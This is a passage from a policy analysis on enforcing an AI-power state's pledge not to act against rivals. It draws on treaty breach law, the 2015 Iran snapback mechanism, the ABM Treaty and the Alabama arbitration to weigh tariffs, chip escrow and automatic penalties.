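If the pledge is a two-party treaty, the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) also allows B to end or suspend it if the other party commits a material breach. Article 60 defines a material breach as an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty" (text reproduced by AALCO, a legal organisation of Asian and African states). Lawyers disagree about whether a trivial violation of an essential provision counts as a material breach.

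In 1988 the United States said it might declare the Soviet Union's Krasnoyarsk radar a material breach of the ABM Treaty, which would have laid the legal basis for abandoning the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. In December 2018 it declared Russia in material breach of a separate treaty on medium-range missiles. It suspended its own obligations under that treaty the following February, and the treaty ended six months later.

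This remedy is nearly useless to B if only A has promised anything, because ending the treaty would free A from its promise. It becomes useful if B has also made a promise that it can suspend, such as not to sabotage A's data centres or not to build certain models. Article 60 lets a treaty set its own rules for breaches, so the drafters could make each of the four outright bans essential and let B suspend its promise while A remained bound.

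### Iran and the snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a stronger remedy, known as snapback. The Security Council lifted its sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. If any participant in the deal told the Council that another was guilty of "significant non-performance", the sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls this a reverse veto. A permanent member can normally use its veto to protect a friendly state from sanctions, but here the vote was on whether to continue the relief, so a single veto could restore the sanctions.

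Britain, France and Germany triggered the mechanism on 28 August 2025. A resolution to continue the sanctions relief got only four of the Council's 15 votes on 19 September, according to the United Nations, and a later attempt to delay the sanctions' return also failed. The UN Secretariat has treated the sanctions as back in force since 27 September.

Russia, China and Iran say that the UN sanctions on Iran never came back. One of their arguments is that the Europeans skipped the nuclear deal's procedure for disputes. That procedure gave a joint commission 15 days, foreign ministers another 15, and an advisory board 15 more to give a non-binding opinion, which the commission would consider for five days. The Europeans had started the procedure in 2020, but the commission never met. Sedehi points out that the Europeans had made the same argument against Iran when it cut back its commitments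 without completing the procedure.

The quarrel has crippled enforcement. The committee that oversees the sanctions works by consensus, so Russia and China can block even its agenda. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*, the Council had to vote in June 2026 on whether to hold a meeting about the committee. In September Russia and China vetoed an extension of the expert panel meant to monitor the sanctions. The panel's members had never been approved, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

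Snapback therefore made it easy to restore the sanctions in law but did little to make anyone apply them. A pledge could use the same method with penalties that need less cooperation. Suppose B and its partners had lowered their tariffs on A's products in return for the pledge. The old tariffs could return after 60 days unless the panel cleared A, and each government could collect them at its own border. The pledge should also specify who may start the 60-day period and which steps must come first, because disputes over those questions let Russia and China deny that the sanctions had been restored.

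### Why bigger penalties need better evidence

Tariffs might not deter a state that expects to gain control of its rivals. Patell and Guest consider two stronger penalties. Under an escrow, A would hand valuable assets to a third party, which would keep them if A broke its promise. Automatic degradation would lock or destroy some of A's own key systems after a first strike, like the power switch mentioned earlier. They compare this second penalty to the Iran snapback, because it takes effect unless someone stops it.

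If A gets its escrowed assets back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and break the promise the next day. Patell and Guest therefore suggest escrowing AI chips, which A could leave abroad indefinitely and still use over the internet. It is harder to decide how much A should escrow, because a loss that would hurt A today might be trivial once AI had made it far richer. A might also take the chips back by force, though it would have to attack the country holding them at the same moment as its victim, before anyone could destroy the chips.

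A large penalty is dangerous if the evidence is poor. Suppose A will accept an average loss of 3 a year from undeserved penalties. If the penalty is 30, A can tolerate a 10% chance each year of a false finding. If it is 300, A can tolerate only a 1% chance. The numbers are invented, but under this rule, if the penalty is ten times as large, false findings must be ten times as rare. A bigger penalty also gives a rival more reason to fake the evidence. Patell and Guest likewise expect that the more A stood to lose, the more certain it would want to be that nobody could manipulate the trigger.

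A vote to stop the penalty would catch some mistakes, but Patell and Guest worry that a state with a decisive advantage could get round it, for example by bullying the voters. A temporary lock would do less harm than destruction if the finding were wrong, but it would also deter less, and A might build new systems that the mechanism did not cover.

Most of the conduct in the sample clause leaves evidence too weak for an automatic penalty. An alarm from B's own monitoring should lead to talks, and a panel finding could bring back the tariffs. Forfeiting a store of chips would make sense only for something like shutting down a country's power supply, and only after investigators from several countries had agreed on who did it. Patell and Guest themselves think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such mechanisms today, and are not sure it should.

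### Does a list permit whatever it leaves out?

If a pledge lists what is banned, a state can argue that whatever the list omits is allowed. Adding an open clause to cover unlisted cases does not always prevent this. The negotiators of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* foresaw new kinds of missile defence "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, and agreed to discuss limits on them. In 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted defences in space, argued that the treaty therefore allowed the United States to develop and test these new kinds of defence. Several senators were furious because the Senate had approved the treaty on a stricter understanding.

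The sample clause goes further than a promise to talk, since the panel could find that an unlisted act was a breach. But this brings back some of the vagueness that the list was meant to remove, and A could fairly object to being penalized for something it had no way of knowing was forbidden. As a compromise, the first such finding could carry no penalty but add the act to the list. A could then use each new method once without penalty, which is a serious problem if the method is devastating. Drafters might therefore allow a penalty for a first act that causes deaths or stops essential services, on the grounds that A should have known it was wrong.

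It also helps to describe effects instead of tools. The 1974 definition covers "the use of any weapons" against another state's territory, which includes a swarm of AI-controlled drones even though nobody had one in mind at the time. A list of AI tools would probably need review every year, compared with every five years under the missile treaty.

### Would a powerful state accept an outside judge?

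Powerful states have occasionally let outsiders judge their conduct. During the American Civil War, British shipyards built warships for the Confederacy, among them the *Alabama*, which destroyed dozens of Northern merchant ships. The United States blamed Britain for letting private companies build them. In 1871 Britain, then the leading naval power, agreed to let five arbitrators decide the dispute, three of them chosen by Italy, Switzerland and Brazil. They found that Britain had not taken enough care, and it paid $15.5 million. Britain agreed to arbitration partly out of self-interest, because American shipyards might have built such ships for its enemies in a future war.

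But that was a single past dispute, and Britain could easily pay the bill. A is being asked to let others judge its future conduct on matters close to its security. States can also change their minds. The United States accepted binding rulings on trade disputes when the World Trade Organization began in 1995, and often changed its rules after losing a case. But it later blocked the appointment of new appeal judges until the appeals body stopped working in December 2019.

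A is therefore more likely to agree to a panel that can only publish its opinion. Such a panel could not stop A, but it would help other states agree on whether A had broken its word, and A would have to explain itself to someone other than B. If A refused even that, B would have some reason to doubt the promise, though A might only be afraid of exposing secrets. B would be most likely to get a panel before A's lead became overwhelming, while A still wanted something from B.
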